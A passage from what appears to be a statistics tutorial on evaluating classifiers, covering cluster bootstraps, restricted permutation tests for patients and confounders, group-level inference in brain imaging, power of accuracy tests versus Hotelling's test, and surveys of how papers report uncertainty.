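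Some tests have both kinds of dependence. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which checks whether AI agents will break European law, collects ten answers to each of 600 requests, which are variations on 60 originals. Its analysis averages the ten answers to each request and then treats each original and its variations as one cluster.

### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap can also account for clusters. The analyst draws ten patients with replacement from the ten in the test set, includes all four recordings of each patient drawn, calculates the accuracy and repeats. For the patient counts above, the percentile interval runs from roughly 42% to 88%. Drawing the 40 recordings individually would give a narrower interval, 50% to 80%, because it would treat recordings from the same patient as independent. As with the ordinary bootstrap, the method works for metrics such as F1 and AUC without a new formula.

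The cluster bootstrap can estimate differences between patients only from the patients in the sample, which is a weakness when there are few of them. With G clusters of equal size, the bootstrap standard error is about √((G − 1)/G) times what it should be, which makes it 5% too small for ten clusters and 29% too small for two. The percentile interval also doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard error. A t-interval calculated from the ten patients' accuracies accounts for both problems and runs from 37% to 93%. With only one patient, every bootstrap sample is identical and the interval has no width.

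Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how serious this is by drawing small tests from two large sets of language-model results. Each GSM-Symbolic test had 100 mathematics problems, but the number of templates they came from varied. Each template produces many variants of one problem. Each SWE-bench test had 40 programming tasks from one or more software projects.

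| Test | Clusters × cases | Coverage of cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 × 2 | 97% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 20 × 5 | 93% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10 × 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench | 8 × 5 | 91% |
| SWE-bench | 4 × 10 | 82% |
| SWE-bench | 2 × 20 | 53% |
| SWE-bench | 1 × 40 | 0% |

Ignoring the clusters was much worse for GSM-Symbolic, where the ordinary interval's coverage fell to 51% with ten templates. But the ordinary interval had 83% coverage for 40 tasks from a single project, so the cluster bootstrap does not always improve on it when there are very few clusters.

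Qiu instead estimates *r* from earlier results and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)r). The estimate was 0.74 for templates, which makes the interval 2.8 times as wide with ten variants per template. It was only 0.037 for software projects, but the interval is still 1.6 times as wide with 40 tasks from one project. With the correction, coverage for ordinary accuracy rose to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests. The correction worked less well for the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage was 76% with ten templates.

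Miller's formula is also affected when there are too few clusters. *GYROval* cites the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller for a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, and gives false-positive rates of 8% to 12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 clusters. In simulations of small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave the intended coverage. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy. For a study of ten patients, the t-interval is simple and at least reflects the small number of patients.

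### When each patient has one label

In a permutation test, the analyst must also shuffle labels only between exchangeable units. If the label records whether a patient has a tumour, all four of that patient's recordings share it, so the analyst must shuffle the labels of whole patients.

With five patients in each class, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to assign the labels. For the patient counts above, with the classifier's predictions fixed, 48 of these labellings give 26 or more recordings classified correctly, so the p-value is 48/252, or 0.19. Shuffling the labels of the 40 recordings individually gave a p-value of 0.056 for the same 26, which greatly overstates the evidence if the recordings come from ten patients.

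The number of patients also limits how small the p-value can be. If the analyst retrains the classifier for every labelling, swapping the names of the two classes leaves the accuracy unchanged for most learning procedures, as in the reanalysis of the vegetative-state study. The true labelling then ties with its swapped version, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With fixed predictions, the swap turns right answers into wrong ones, so there is no such tie and the minimum is 1/252.

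| Patients per class | Labellings | Smallest p-value with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

A study with three patients per class cannot give a significant result at the 5% level in this test, even with a million cells from each patient. Wadduwage and colleagues found many published microscopy and spectroscopy studies that trained classifiers on thousands or more measurements from only tens of specimens. They recommend shuffling the specimens' labels and retraining the classifier after each shuffle.

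Images of handwritten digits illustrate the problem. The digits 0 to 4 form one class and 5 to 9 the other, so each digit is like a patient with many recordings. A neural network reached high accuracy, but it could do about as well with other divisions of the ten digits into two classes, because it only had to recognise each digit and learn its class. The accuracy was therefore not significant. Rotating the digits 0 to 4 by about 45 degrees created a real difference between the two classes, and the accuracy was then clearly higher for the true labelling than for the others.

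### When labels vary within a patient

Other studies measure each patient under both conditions, for example before and after an operation. The analyst should then shuffle labels only within each patient. This does not change how many recordings each patient has in each class, so the procedure tests whether the classifier can distinguish the conditions within a patient.

Suppose that five patients each have three recordings of class A and one of class B, and another five each have one of A and three of B. A classifier that identified the patient and always predicted that patient's more common label would be right on 30 of the 40 recordings, without using any difference between A and B within a patient. Shuffling all 40 labels freely gives a p-value of 0.002. Shuffling labels only within each patient gives a p-value of 1, because every shuffle also leaves 30 correct.

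Such designs also allow far more labellings. If each of ten patients has two recordings of each class, there are six ways to label each patient's recordings and 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, ways to label them all.

Even within a patient, the unit to shuffle may be larger than a single recording. In *Multivariate decoding of cerebral blood flow measures in a clinical model*, O'Muircheartaigh, Marquand and colleagues (2014) scanned 20 men before and after wisdom tooth removal, with six scans per session. Scans from one session share a label and resemble each other, so shuffling their labels individually would repeat the mistake of shuffling single scans in a block design.

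The researchers left out all of one man's scans at a time for testing, shuffled the labels at the level of the person and repeated the whole cross-validation 1,000 times. The classifier distinguished scans taken before surgery from those taken after it with 94.7% accuracy (p < 0.001). Its accuracy in distinguishing left-sided from right-sided operations was only 52.5%, which was not significant.

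### The groups option in scikit-learn

Scikit-learn's *permutation_test_score* is a convenient way to run a permutation test with retraining in Python. Its `groups` option takes a patient number for each recording and shuffles labels only among recordings from the same patient. This option therefore suits studies in which labels vary within a patient.

Shuffling labels within each patient's group changes nothing if each patient has only one label, because the swapped labels are identical. Lightrun's *permutation_test_score shuffling when a group enforces a specific label*, a copy of a bug report from 2021, describes a user whose labels came back unchanged after each of ten shuffles in a row. The user had expected the function to shuffle whole groups. One of the library's developers discussed adding a parameter for that, but the documented behaviour is still to shuffle within groups.

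If the data splits are fixed and the learning procedure uses no random numbers, every shuffled score equals the true score and the p-value is 1. If the splits are random, the scores differ only because of the splits, and the p-value is meaningless. Leaving out `groups` is worse, because the function then shuffles single recordings and can produce false positives.

This problem is harder to avoid because scikit-learn also passes the patient numbers in `groups` to the cross-validation splitter, which needs them to keep each patient's recordings together. An analyst with one label per patient can write a short loop that shuffles the labels among patients, copies each patient's new label to their recordings and repeats the grouped cross-validation. Alternatively, the analyst can average each patient's recordings into one case and use the function without `groups`.

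### Measuring accuracy in many people

In many brain-imaging studies, researchers train and test a separate classifier for each person and then want to draw a conclusion about people in general. The same problem arises with the junk filter, which has many users.

Two simple methods are common. The first adds up the correct answers of all participants and applies a binomial test to the total. Brodersen, Mathys and colleagues (2012) object in *Bayesian Mixed-Effects Inference on Classification Performance in Hierarchical Data Sets* that this assumes everyone has the same true accuracy, so one person with many trials can dominate the result. The second is a t-test of whether participants' average accuracy exceeds 50%. It allows for differences between people but gives an accuracy based on ten trials the same weight as one based on 1,000.

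Johannes Stelzer, Yi Chen and Robert Turner proposed a permutation method for such studies in 2013. Stelzer (2015), in *Statistical inference and multiple testing correction in MVPA*, explains that accuracies take only certain values and do not follow a normal distribution, as a t-test assumes. The method has four steps:

1. Shuffle the labels within each participant several times and repeat that participant's cross-validation for each shuffle.
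2. Draw one shuffled accuracy at random from each participant and average them.
3. Repeat step 2 thousands of times.
4. Compare the true group average with these shuffled averages.

Two later studies, *No Evidence for Neural Overlap between Unconsciously Processed and Imagined Stimuli* and *Identifying content-invariant neural signatures of perceptual vividness*, used 25 shuffles per participant and 10,000 group averages. For 20 people, that requires only 500 repetitions of the cross-validation. The small number matters because such studies often repeat the analysis at thousands of brain locations. In 100 simulated group studies whose data contained no information, a 5% threshold should have produced about five false patches of significant brain locations. Stelzer reports 17 for the t-test and one for the permutation method.

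Steps 2 and 3 resample shuffled results, not participants. Every participant appears once in every average, so the method does not simulate recruiting a new group, although papers often call these steps a bootstrap.

Brodersen and colleagues model the differences between people directly. Person *j* has a true accuracy π_j and gets k_j of n_j trials right:

k_j ~ Binomial(n_j, π_j), and π_j ~ Beta(α, β).

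The beta distribution describes how true accuracies vary across the population, with a mean of α/(α + β). Because α and β are unknown, the method assigns them a prior distribution and uses simulation to find which values are plausible given everyone's results. It then computes an interval for the population mean and the probability that this mean is 50% or less. Unlike a p-value, this is a probability that the hypothesis is true, though it depends on the prior and the model.

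The model also improves the estimate for each person by pulling it towards the group average. If α were 13 and β were 7, the group average would be 65%. The estimate for a person with 10 correct out of 10 would be (13 + 10)/(20 + 10), or 77%. For a person with 100 out of 100, it would be 94%, because the group average has less influence when there are more trials. Brodersen and colleagues extend the approach to balanced accuracy. The model's main weakness for small studies is that it assumes a person's trials are independent, which cross-validation can violate.

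### What a group t-test shows

Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, raise a different objection to the t-test, which would apply even if accuracies were normally distributed. A t-test on changes in brain activity can show a typical effect because, if there is no consistent effect, increases in some people and decreases in others could cancel out. They argue that true accuracy cannot fall below chance in this way, because it is 50% if a person's data contain no information about the labels and above 50% if they do.

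The population average can therefore equal 50% only if nobody's data contain any information, so a significant t-test shows only that some people's data do. For example, if 3 of 20 participants score 80% and the other 17 score exactly 50%, the average is 54.5% and the one-sided t-test gives a p-value of 0.04.

Allefeld and colleagues attribute measured accuracies below 50% to noise or to flaws in the cross-validation, such as changes between recording sessions. A particular trained classifier can also learn a weak pattern backwards and have a true accuracy below 50%, so their argument is best read as applying to how a reasonable learning procedure performs on average.

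The same objection applies to Stelzer's method, whose shuffles remove the information from every participant at once. Allefeld and colleagues also raise it against Brodersen and colleagues' model, because its beta distribution allows true accuracies below 50% and its conclusion still concerns the mean. The mean is a reasonable target for a company that wants to know how well its product works on average, but the wrong one for a claim that most people's brains carry a certain kind of information.

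For that claim, Allefeld and colleagues propose testing the share of people with an effect, using the lowest accuracy among the *N* participants. Let *q* be the probability that a person without any information would score at least that high, and *g* the share of the population with information. A person with information reaches the lowest score with a probability of at most 1, so the probability that all *N* participants reach it is at most

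[(1 − g)q + g]ᴺ.

To test whether more than half the population has an effect, the analyst sets *g* to 0.5. If the lowest of 12 participants has a *q* of 0.2, the p-value is 0.6¹², or 0.002. That participant's result would not be significant alone, but if half the population had no effect, at least one of the 12 would probably have scored lower. However, a single poor result can make the test non-significant. If the lowest participant has a *q* of 0.9, the p-value is 0.54.

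The sample size also limits the conclusion. With 12 participants, even perfect results cannot show at the 5% level that more than about 78% of people have the effect. Allefeld and colleagues applied the method to brain scans of 12 people looking at pictures from four categories. After they corrected for testing many locations, the highest share they could establish was 70%. The method found information about the category in at least some people at about 27% of brain locations, compared with 14% for the t-test. It reached the 70% limit at about half of the locations where it found information.

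## What a significant accuracy shows

Rejecting the null hypothesis that labels and features are unrelated is evidence that they are related in the population that supplied the cases. The relationship may still be too weak to use, come from something the researcher didn't mean to study, or be absent in other populations. The schizophrenia models failed in other clinical trials, and nobody could have predicted that from a tiny p-value in the trial that supplied their training data.

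### Significant and useless

Suppose that a classifier gets 5,100 of 10,000 balanced test cases right. The one-sided binomial p-value is 0.023, lower than the 0.040 for 26 out of 40. But the accuracy is only 51%, and the Wilson interval runs from 50.0% to 52.0%. A doctor who used this classifier on 100 patients could expect one more correct diagnosis than from tossing a coin. (Someone placing thousands of very cheap bets might still find it valuable, so usefulness depends on the application.)

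The p-value depends on the size of the test set as well as on the accuracy. A classifier with a true accuracy of 51% has about a 5% chance of a significant result with 40 test cases and a 64% chance with 10,000. With 100,000 cases, a significant result is almost certain, though the true accuracy is still 51%.

### When the classifier recognises the scanner

A confounder is a variable related to both the features and the labels that can make a classifier look as if it has learned something else. Suppose the 40 test cases are brain scans of 20 patients and 20 healthy people. Scanner 1 scanned 15 patients and 5 healthy people, scanner 2 scanned the rest, and images from scanner 1 are slightly brighter. A classifier that labels every brighter image "patient" is right on 30 of the 40.

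Ordinary label shuffling breaks the link between label and scanner as well as the link between label and disease. The shuffled scores therefore average 20, and the p-value for 30 correct is 0.002. Rejecting the null hypothesis is correct because brightness carries information about the labels in these data, although it would carry none in a hospital that scans everyone on the same machine.

Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the population in which the classifier will be used. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) focuses on variables that are associated with the label in the development data but not in the target population. If older people in the target population are more likely to have a disease, age is a legitimate predictor. But a researcher who wants to know whether brain scans add information beyond age still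 has to separate their contributions.

Chaibub Neto (2018) points out in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* that confounding is especially hard to avoid in studies that people join through their own phones. Participants select themselves, so those with a disease may differ from the healthy volunteers in age or sex. Matching the groups helps but discards data. In the scanner example, keeping equal numbers of patients and healthy people from each scanner would leave only 20 of the 40 cases.

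Chaibub Neto instead uses restricted permutations, which shuffle labels only among cases with the same value of the confounder. Here the analyst shuffles the labels within each scanner, so scanner 1 keeps 15 "patient" labels in every shuffle. The table adds a classifier that also responds to the disease. On scanner 1, it correctly classifies 14 of the 15 patients and 3 of the 5 healthy people. On scanner 2, it correctly classifies 3 of the 5 patients and 14 of the 15 healthy people.

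| Classifier, with fixed predictions | Correct | Ordinary shuffles: average | p-value | Within scanners: average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises only the scanner | 30 | 20 | 0.002 | 30 | 1 |
| Responds to disease as well | 34 | 20 | 0.00001 | 26 | 0.001 |

The p-value of 0.001 is good evidence that the predictions of the classifier with 34 correct answers are related to the diagnosis even among images from one scanner.

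Earlier work had used restricted permutations for this purpose. Chaibub Neto also uses them to detect whether an algorithm has learned the confounder. Shuffling labels within each scanner leaves the scanner as the only link between labels and images, so a high average score suggests that the algorithm has learned this link.

Above-chance accuracy after shuffling within scanners doesn't by itself show that a classifier has learned about scanners. A perfect classifier that responds only to the disease would answer "patient" for 15 of the 20 images from scanner 1, because 15 of those people are patients. After the labels are shuffled within scanners, it would still be right on 25 of the 40 cases on average, and the average of 26 in the table is hardly higher. Retraining on the shuffled labels doesn't remove the problem, because the disease is more common among people on scanner 1 and the classifier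 can use the disease as a proxy for the scanner.

A better check compares people with the same diagnosis. The classifier with 34 correct answers recognises 14 of 15 patients on scanner 1 but only 3 of 5 on scanner 2. It misclassifies 2 of 5 healthy people as patients on scanner 1, compared with 1 of 15 on scanner 2. Shuffling the scanner names within each diagnosis, while keeping the diagnoses and predictions fixed, gives a p-value of 0.028. This suggests that the scanner influences the predictions, although sicker patients on scanner 1 could produce part of the pattern. The shuffle tests conditional independence, which means that predictions and scanner are unrelated once the diagnosis is known. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders on mobile health diagnostic* (2019) compares restricted permutations with tests built on causal reasoning.

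These methods work only for recorded confounders, and only if patients and healthy people overlap on them. If scanner 1 had imaged every patient and scanner 2 every healthy person, shuffling labels within each scanner would leave every label unchanged, and no analysis of these data alone could separate the effect of the disease from that of the scanner.

### Shuffling features within classes

Ojala and Garriga's test with shuffled features instead checks whether the classifier exploits relationships between features. Within each class, the analyst shuffles the values of each feature separately among the cases. Every feature keeps its relationship to the label, but a case now combines values from different cases. The null hypothesis is that the features are independent of one another within each class. A small p-value means that the classifier does better on the real data than it usually does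 on the shuffled data, so it benefits from some dependence between features.

In the earlier example where the class depends on whether two features have the same sign, a flexible classifier can reach 100% accuracy. After each feature is shuffled within the classes, it is still positive about half the time in each class, but its sign is no longer related to the other feature's. Accuracy therefore falls to about 50%, and the test rejects the null hypothesis. If each feature contributes separately, shuffling makes little difference to accuracy, and the analyst might then try a simpler classifier that treats the features one at a time.

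The test detects only dependence that helps the classifier, so a large p-value doesn't show that the features are independent. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote of nine yes-or-no features, each of which agrees with the label in 65% of cases in both classes. If all nine are copies of one measurement, the vote is right 65% of the time. Shuffling within classes makes the copies independent of one another within each class, and the accuracy of the vote rises to 83%. The p-value would therefore be close to 1, even though the original features are identical.

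### Accuracy is often a weak test statistic

An analyst who only wants to know whether two classes differ doesn't need a classifier. Hotelling's T² test, from 1931, compares the feature means directly. Its statistic is proportional to

(x̄₁ − x̄₀)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₀),

where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the lists of feature means in the two classes and Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within a class. With many features and few cases, Σ̂ is unreliable, and newer versions of the test simplify or stabilise it. The analyst can calculate a p-value for any of these statistics by shuffling the labels, just as for accuracy.

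Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2017), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, compared how often the two approaches detect a real difference, known as their power. Their basic simulation had 40 cases with 23 normally distributed features, and the two classes differed by a quarter or half of a standard deviation in every feature. They generated 1,000 data sets for each setting and used 300 shuffles per test. The accuracy tests used linear classifiers, half of them scored by four-fold cross-validation and half on their own training cases. All the tests kept their false-positive rate below 5%, but the versions of Hotelling's test designed for many features detected the difference more often than the accuracy tests.

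Real brain scans gave a similar result. About 200 people had each listened to 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds, and Rosenblatt and colleagues looked for small brain regions whose activity distinguished the two. The direct test found 1,232 regions and the accuracy test found 441, including 399 that the direct test also found. Nobody knows which regions truly respond differently to the two kinds of sound. But both tests used the same shuffles and controlled false discoveries in the same way, so the most likely explanation for the difference is that the direct test has greater power.

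Rosenblatt and colleagues partly blame the coarseness of accuracy. On 40 cases, it can take only 41 values, and a case counts as correct whether it lies just inside the boundary or far from it. As in the running example, ties can also push a permutation test's false-positive rate well below 5%, which reduces its power. They tried to recover that power by rejecting the null hypothesis at random for some borderline results, but this helped only slightly. More of the loss therefore probably comes from the information discarded when each case is reduced to right or wrong.

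Cross-validation also uses the data inefficiently, because each classifier trains on only some of the cases. The simulations somewhat favoured the direct tests, because the classes differed in their means, which those tests are designed to detect. The direct tests' advantage was smaller with heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are more common. It disappeared when the features were correlated and the classes differed in a direction in which cases of the same class varied little.

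Kim and colleagues derived the size of the penalty mathematically for two normal populations that differ only in their means. Let *n* be the number of cases, *d* the number of features and Δ² the squared distance between the class means, measured relative to the variation within classes. Half the cases are in each class, and the classifier trains on half the data and is tested on the other half. If the covariance matrix is known and *n* and *d* are both large, the power at the 5% level is approximately

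Φ(nΔ²/√(32d) − 1.645) for Hotelling's test,

Φ(nΔ²/√(32πd) − 1.645) for the accuracy of a linear discriminant analysis.

The only difference is the π under the square root, so the accuracy test needs √π, or about 1.77, times as many cases for the same power. When Hotelling's test has 80% power, the accuracy test has about 40%. Rosenblatt and colleagues had inferred from a 2016 draft of the same work that the accuracy test needs at least 6.3 times as many cases, but the published figure is 1.77.

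In this theory, the accuracy of even the best possible classifier approaches 50% as the data grow, but both tests can still detect that the classes differ. Detecting a difference between two classes is easier than classifying individual cases. For classifiers in general, Kim and colleagues prove that the power of the permutation test approaches 100% as the data grow, if the true accuracy stays at least a fixed margin above 50%.

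They advise using a direct test when data are scarce and the researcher can specify the expected difference. For images of two beetle species, where nobody can say in advance which combination of pixels will differ, they recommend a flexible classifier. In the example with the two signs, for instance, both classes have the same feature means, so Hotelling's test would almost never find a difference that a flexible classifier could learn perfectly. A direct test also cannot replace an accuracy test when the classifier itself is the product, as in a diagnostic device.

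Researchers who do test accuracy can gain power by changing how they estimate it. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that out-of-bag accuracy detected more differences than four-fold cross-validation, though still fewer than the direct tests. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021), a study of classifiers for brain activity, found that repeatedly splitting the data in half gave the most power of the schemes compared, despite slightly lower accuracy. This fits the earlier finding that accuracy from repeated two-fold cross-validation has an unusually narrow spread on random labels. The scheme with the most power is not necessarily the best one for estimating the final classifier's accuracy.

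### Accuracies below 50%

Cross-validation sometimes gives an accuracy well below 50%. *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) shows that this can happen with linear classifiers when the sample and the difference between classes are both small.

The cause is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each class has 12 cases with one feature, and that three-fold cross-validation trains on 8 cases per class and tests on 4. Let D be the difference between the class means in the whole data set. Then

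D = ⅔ D_train + ⅓ D_test.

If D is zero, D_test equals −2 × D_train. The class with the higher mean in the training part then has the lower mean in the test part, so the classifier learns the wrong direction. This happens in every fold, so averaging over the folds doesn't help.

Jo Etzel, who writes a blog on classifying brain activity, illustrated the problem in a post about the paper *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (2016). The example had two simulated classes of 12 cases each, with true means of 0.1 and −0.1. In one fold, the class with the higher mean in the training cases had the lower mean in the test cases, and the classifier got one of the eight test cases right.

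Low scores in some data sets are balanced by scores slightly above chance in many others. With random labels, the earlier procedure with one yes-or-no feature occasionally scores zero and otherwise always scores above 50%. Jamalabadi and colleagues likewise found that the most common accuracy was above chance. Counting how many participants score above 50% is therefore misleading, and so is using a test that assumes a symmetric distribution. Jamalabadi and colleagues recommend reporting p-values from shuffled labels.

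Etzel agrees with that advice but doubts their permutation scheme, because some of their shuffled distributions had odd shapes and a sound scheme should usually give a roughly normal one. The yes-or-no example shows that a valid scheme can produce a very lopsided distribution, so an odd shape doesn't prove that something is wrong, but it is a good reason to look for mislabelled cases or folds with unequal class sizes. Mistakes in removing a confounder can have the same effect. Subtracting the confounder's influence from the features using all the cases before cross-validation can push accuracy below chance, and doing the subtraction inside each training set avoids this.

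An analyst whose classifier gets 14 out of 40 cases right (35%) in cross-validation should not reverse the predictions and claim 65% accuracy. The below-chance score comes from dividing one sample into parts, and there is no reason to expect it in new cases. Etzel reads such scores as a sign of poor performance.

### Is the null worth testing?

A common objection to all these tests is that rejecting the null shows little. Features and labels in real data are rarely exactly independent, even if only because of a small confounder, so a large enough study will reject the null for almost any sensible classifier.

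In *Significance tests or confidence intervals*, a 2013 paper on comparing classifiers, Berrar and Lozano similarly argue that conclusions should rest mainly on the estimated size of an effect and its confidence interval, because a p-value mixes the size of the effect with the uncertainty about it. The classifier with 5,100 correct answers out of 10,000 and the one with 26 out of 40 have similar p-values, but their confidence intervals are 50.0% to 52.0% and 49.5% to 77.9%. These intervals suggest abandoning the first classifier and collecting more data on the second.

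Selecting results by significance also exaggerates accuracy in small studies. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% has about a 13% chance of scoring 26 or more out of 40 (65%). If only significant results are published, every published study of this classifier will report at least 65%. A confidence interval shows readers that much lower values are plausible, but it does not correct for the selection.

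In a small exploratory study, the only question may be whether any signal exists. For a patient who seems to be in a vegetative state, reliable evidence of following commands would matter even if the classifier were right only 60% of the time. The permutation test is also better justified than the confidence interval in such studies. If the labels are exchangeable and the analysis is repeated correctly, the test's false-positive rate is at most 5% at any sample size. Intervals for cross-validated accuracy rely on approximations, and the corrected interval for 26 correct out of 40 ran from 40% to 90%.

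This argument supports testing whether the classes differ more strongly than it supports using accuracy for the test. Rosenblatt and colleagues find the popularity of accuracy tests puzzling, and suspect that researchers fit a classifier first and only then ask whether the classes differ. Researchers who started with that question would often choose a direct test and be more likely to detect a difference.

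Confidence intervals don't correct for confounding either. The classifier that was right on 34 of the 40 brain scans has a Wilson interval from 71% to 93%, which looks impressive but doesn't separate out any effect of the scanner.

If 50% accuracy is too low a standard, the analyst can test against a higher one. For example, if a classifier needs at least 60% accuracy to be worth using, a binomial test against 60% gives a p-value of 0.32 for 26 correct predictions out of 40, so there is little evidence that the classifier is accurate enough. Shuffling the labels can't provide this test, because it only simulates data in which the features carry no information about the labels.

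## How often applied machine learning uses these methods

Surveys suggest that most published papers report accuracy without any interval or test. The surveys' counts are easy to misread because they cover different practices, and a paper can use any one without the others. A measure of spread, such as the standard deviation across folds, describes how much a set of scores varies and is not a confidence interval. Some significance tests compare two classifiers, and others test one classifier against the null hypothesis that the features carry no information about the labels.

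### Bioinformatics in 2010 and 2011

In *Design and Analysis of Classifier Learning Experiments in Bioinformatics*, İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın examined 1,532 papers published in three journals in 2010 and 2011 and found 246 that used classification. Many of these used small data sets. About 23% used data sets with 10 to 99 cases, and 55% used data sets with 100 to 999 (some papers used several).

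Although 93% of the 246 papers used more than one model, only about 21% used a statistical test to compare them. Some of the others gave standard deviations without a test, and some declared one algorithm better based on a single score for each.

The paired t-test was the most common test, used in 18 papers, followed by Wilcoxon's signed-rank test in 14. Two papers used a permutation test and one used a bootstrap test. A paired t-test on cross-validation folds treats the folds as independent, so even the papers that used a test may have overstated their evidence.

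These figures are all for comparisons between classifiers. A permutation test for that purpose usually swaps the two classifiers' results at random and leaves the labels unchanged. The count of two papers therefore doesn't measure how often bioinformaticians shuffled labels to check whether a classifier did better than guessing.

The survey also lists "bootstrapping" in 4% of the papers, but here the term means drawing training sets, not computing a confidence interval. In the procedure İrsoy and colleagues describe, the analyst trains on a bootstrap sample and tests on the whole data set, so about 63% of the test cases also appear in the training sample. One-nearest-neighbour would then score about 82% on random labels, which is why the out-of-bag method tests only on the cases left out.

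### Medical imaging in 2023

Two later surveys cover MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image analysis that accepted 730 papers in 2023. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining a structure such as a tumour in an image. Of these, 54.8% gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals.

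In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) also examined the conference's 126 classification papers. Among both classification and segmentation papers, more than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% and 10%, respectively, supported their conclusions with a significance test.

Their supplement lists confidence intervals for 12% of classification papers, but this is a share of the papers that reported any uncertainty, not of all 126. More than half of the 126 reported no uncertainty, so at most seven papers, or about 6% of the total, reported confidence intervals. The segmentation figures fit this reading. The supplement lists standard deviations for 47% of papers, and the 2024 survey gives the same figure as 47% of the papers that reported variability, or 21% of all segmentation papers.

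| Practice | Bioinformatics, 246 classification papers | MICCAI, 126 classification papers | MICCAI, 221 segmentation papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any measure of spread | Not counted | Under half | 45% |
| Confidence interval | Not counted | At most 7 papers | 1 paper |
| Test between methods | 21% | 13% | 10% |
| Test against no label information | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The standard deviations could rarely substitute for a confidence interval. No classification paper and only five segmentation papers reported a standard deviation calculated on an independent test set. The rest used the spread across folds or training configurations, or did not make clear what they measured. In the 2024 survey, 61.7% of the segmentation papers with a standard deviation did not explain how they calculated it. A reader who sees "65% ± 4%" in such a paper can't tell whether the 4% is the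 spread across folds, random seeds or something else, and so can't convert it into a confidence interval.

Outside medical imaging, Christodoulou and colleagues quote a report on the 2019 reproducibility programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For 36% of papers, authors answered that error bars were not applicable to their results. Because authors were describing their own work, this figure isn't comparable with the MICCAI counts.

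### Do the missing intervals matter?

The 2024 survey estimated the missing confidence intervals for 77 segmentation papers that gave enough information. Segmentation is usually scored from 0 to 1 by how well the predicted outline overlaps with the correct one. The median interval was 0.03 wide, three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up. In 64.9% of the papers, the runner-up's score was inside the best method's interval.

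This check doesn't account for the uncertainty in the runner-up's score or the pairing of results on the same images, so it doesn't show that 64.9% of the differences were insignificant. The reconstruction is better evidence that the individual scores were imprecise than that the rankings were wrong.

In the 2025 survey, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated, for each of 43 classification papers with the necessary figures, the probability that the second-ranked method was actually at least as accurate as the first. This comparison depends only on images that exactly one method classifies correctly. Papers rarely report how many there are, so the researchers assumed a typical value for the share of images that both methods classify correctly, based on other medical-imaging tasks, where the median was 67%.

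Suppose two classifiers score 81% and 80% on 500 images, the median test-set size, and both classify the same 67% correctly. The first alone is right on another 70 images, and the second alone on another 65. With a prior that favours neither, the probability that the second is at least as good as the first is about 33%. Lowering that probability to 5% would take roughly 7,300 images if the percentages stayed the same.

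By this method, the probability was above 5% in 86% of the papers and above 30% in 58%. These percentages may be somewhat too high, because the researchers assumed an overlap of 67%, which is impossible for very accurate classifiers. If one classifier scores 95% and the other 94%, both must be right on at least 89% of the images. The researchers replaced impossible values with the nearest possible one, here 89%, at which the two classifiers never make a mistake on the same image. Real classifiers often fail on the same difficult images, so their overlap is higher. With 500 images, the estimated probability is 25% at an overlap of 89% but 16% at a more realistic 92%.

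The researchers repeated the analysis with a lower and a higher overlap, but this doesn't solve the problem, because even their higher value of 83% is impossible here and is raised to 89%. Still, 16% is well above 5%, and a one-point lead on 500 images is weak evidence under any plausible assumption.

### Large test sets and high accuracies

Neither these surveys nor the one in bioinformatics counted how many papers tested against the null hypothesis of no label information. Many of the papers they cover had little reason to run such a test. On 500 balanced test cases, an accuracy of 54% is significant in a one-sided binomial test, and papers that propose new methods for reading X-rays usually report much higher accuracy.

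Olivier Grisel, a developer of the Python library scikit-learn, wrote on its mailing list in 2017 that the library's permutation test is useless for a model with 90% accuracy, because everyone already knows that such a model beats guessing. The test is for very small or noisy data sets, for example when a classifier of two balanced classes is right about 52% of the time.

This is good advice when the classes are balanced, the cases are independent and the evaluation is sound. Otherwise even a high accuracy may need a permutation test. Ambroise and McLachlan, for example, found near-zero errors on shuffled labels.

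Confidence intervals are still necessary with large test sets, although they are narrower. At 80% accuracy, the Wald margin is ±3.5 percentage points with 500 images. A quarter of the MICCAI classification papers with a test set had 98 images or fewer, which gives a margin of about ±8 points or more. Even at the upper quartile of 4,970 images, the margin is ±1.1 points, slightly more than the median difference of one point between the two best methods.

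### Computing time

Computing time is a poor reason to leave out a confidence interval for test-set accuracy, because Wilson's formula takes one line and the bootstrap only resamples existing predictions. A permutation test that retrains the model for each shuffle can take much longer. If one training run takes an hour, 1,000 shuffles with five-fold cross-validation take 5,000 hours, or about seven months on one machine.

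Permutation tests take very little computing time for small data sets and simple classifiers. Scikit-learn's official example, *Test with permutations the significance of a classification score*, classifies 150 iris flowers with a linear support vector machine and two-fold cross-validation. It shuffles the labels 1,000 times with the real measurements and another 1,000 times with random features. The whole script does about 4,000 training runs in 15 seconds.

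Permutation tests can still be difficult to run in studies with many analyses. The 2026 study of brain-computer interfaces used label shuffling only for its six-class task. It also analysed dozens of combinations of two, four and five mental tasks, and each shuffle required repeating feature extraction, feature selection and training for every participant.

### Software defaults

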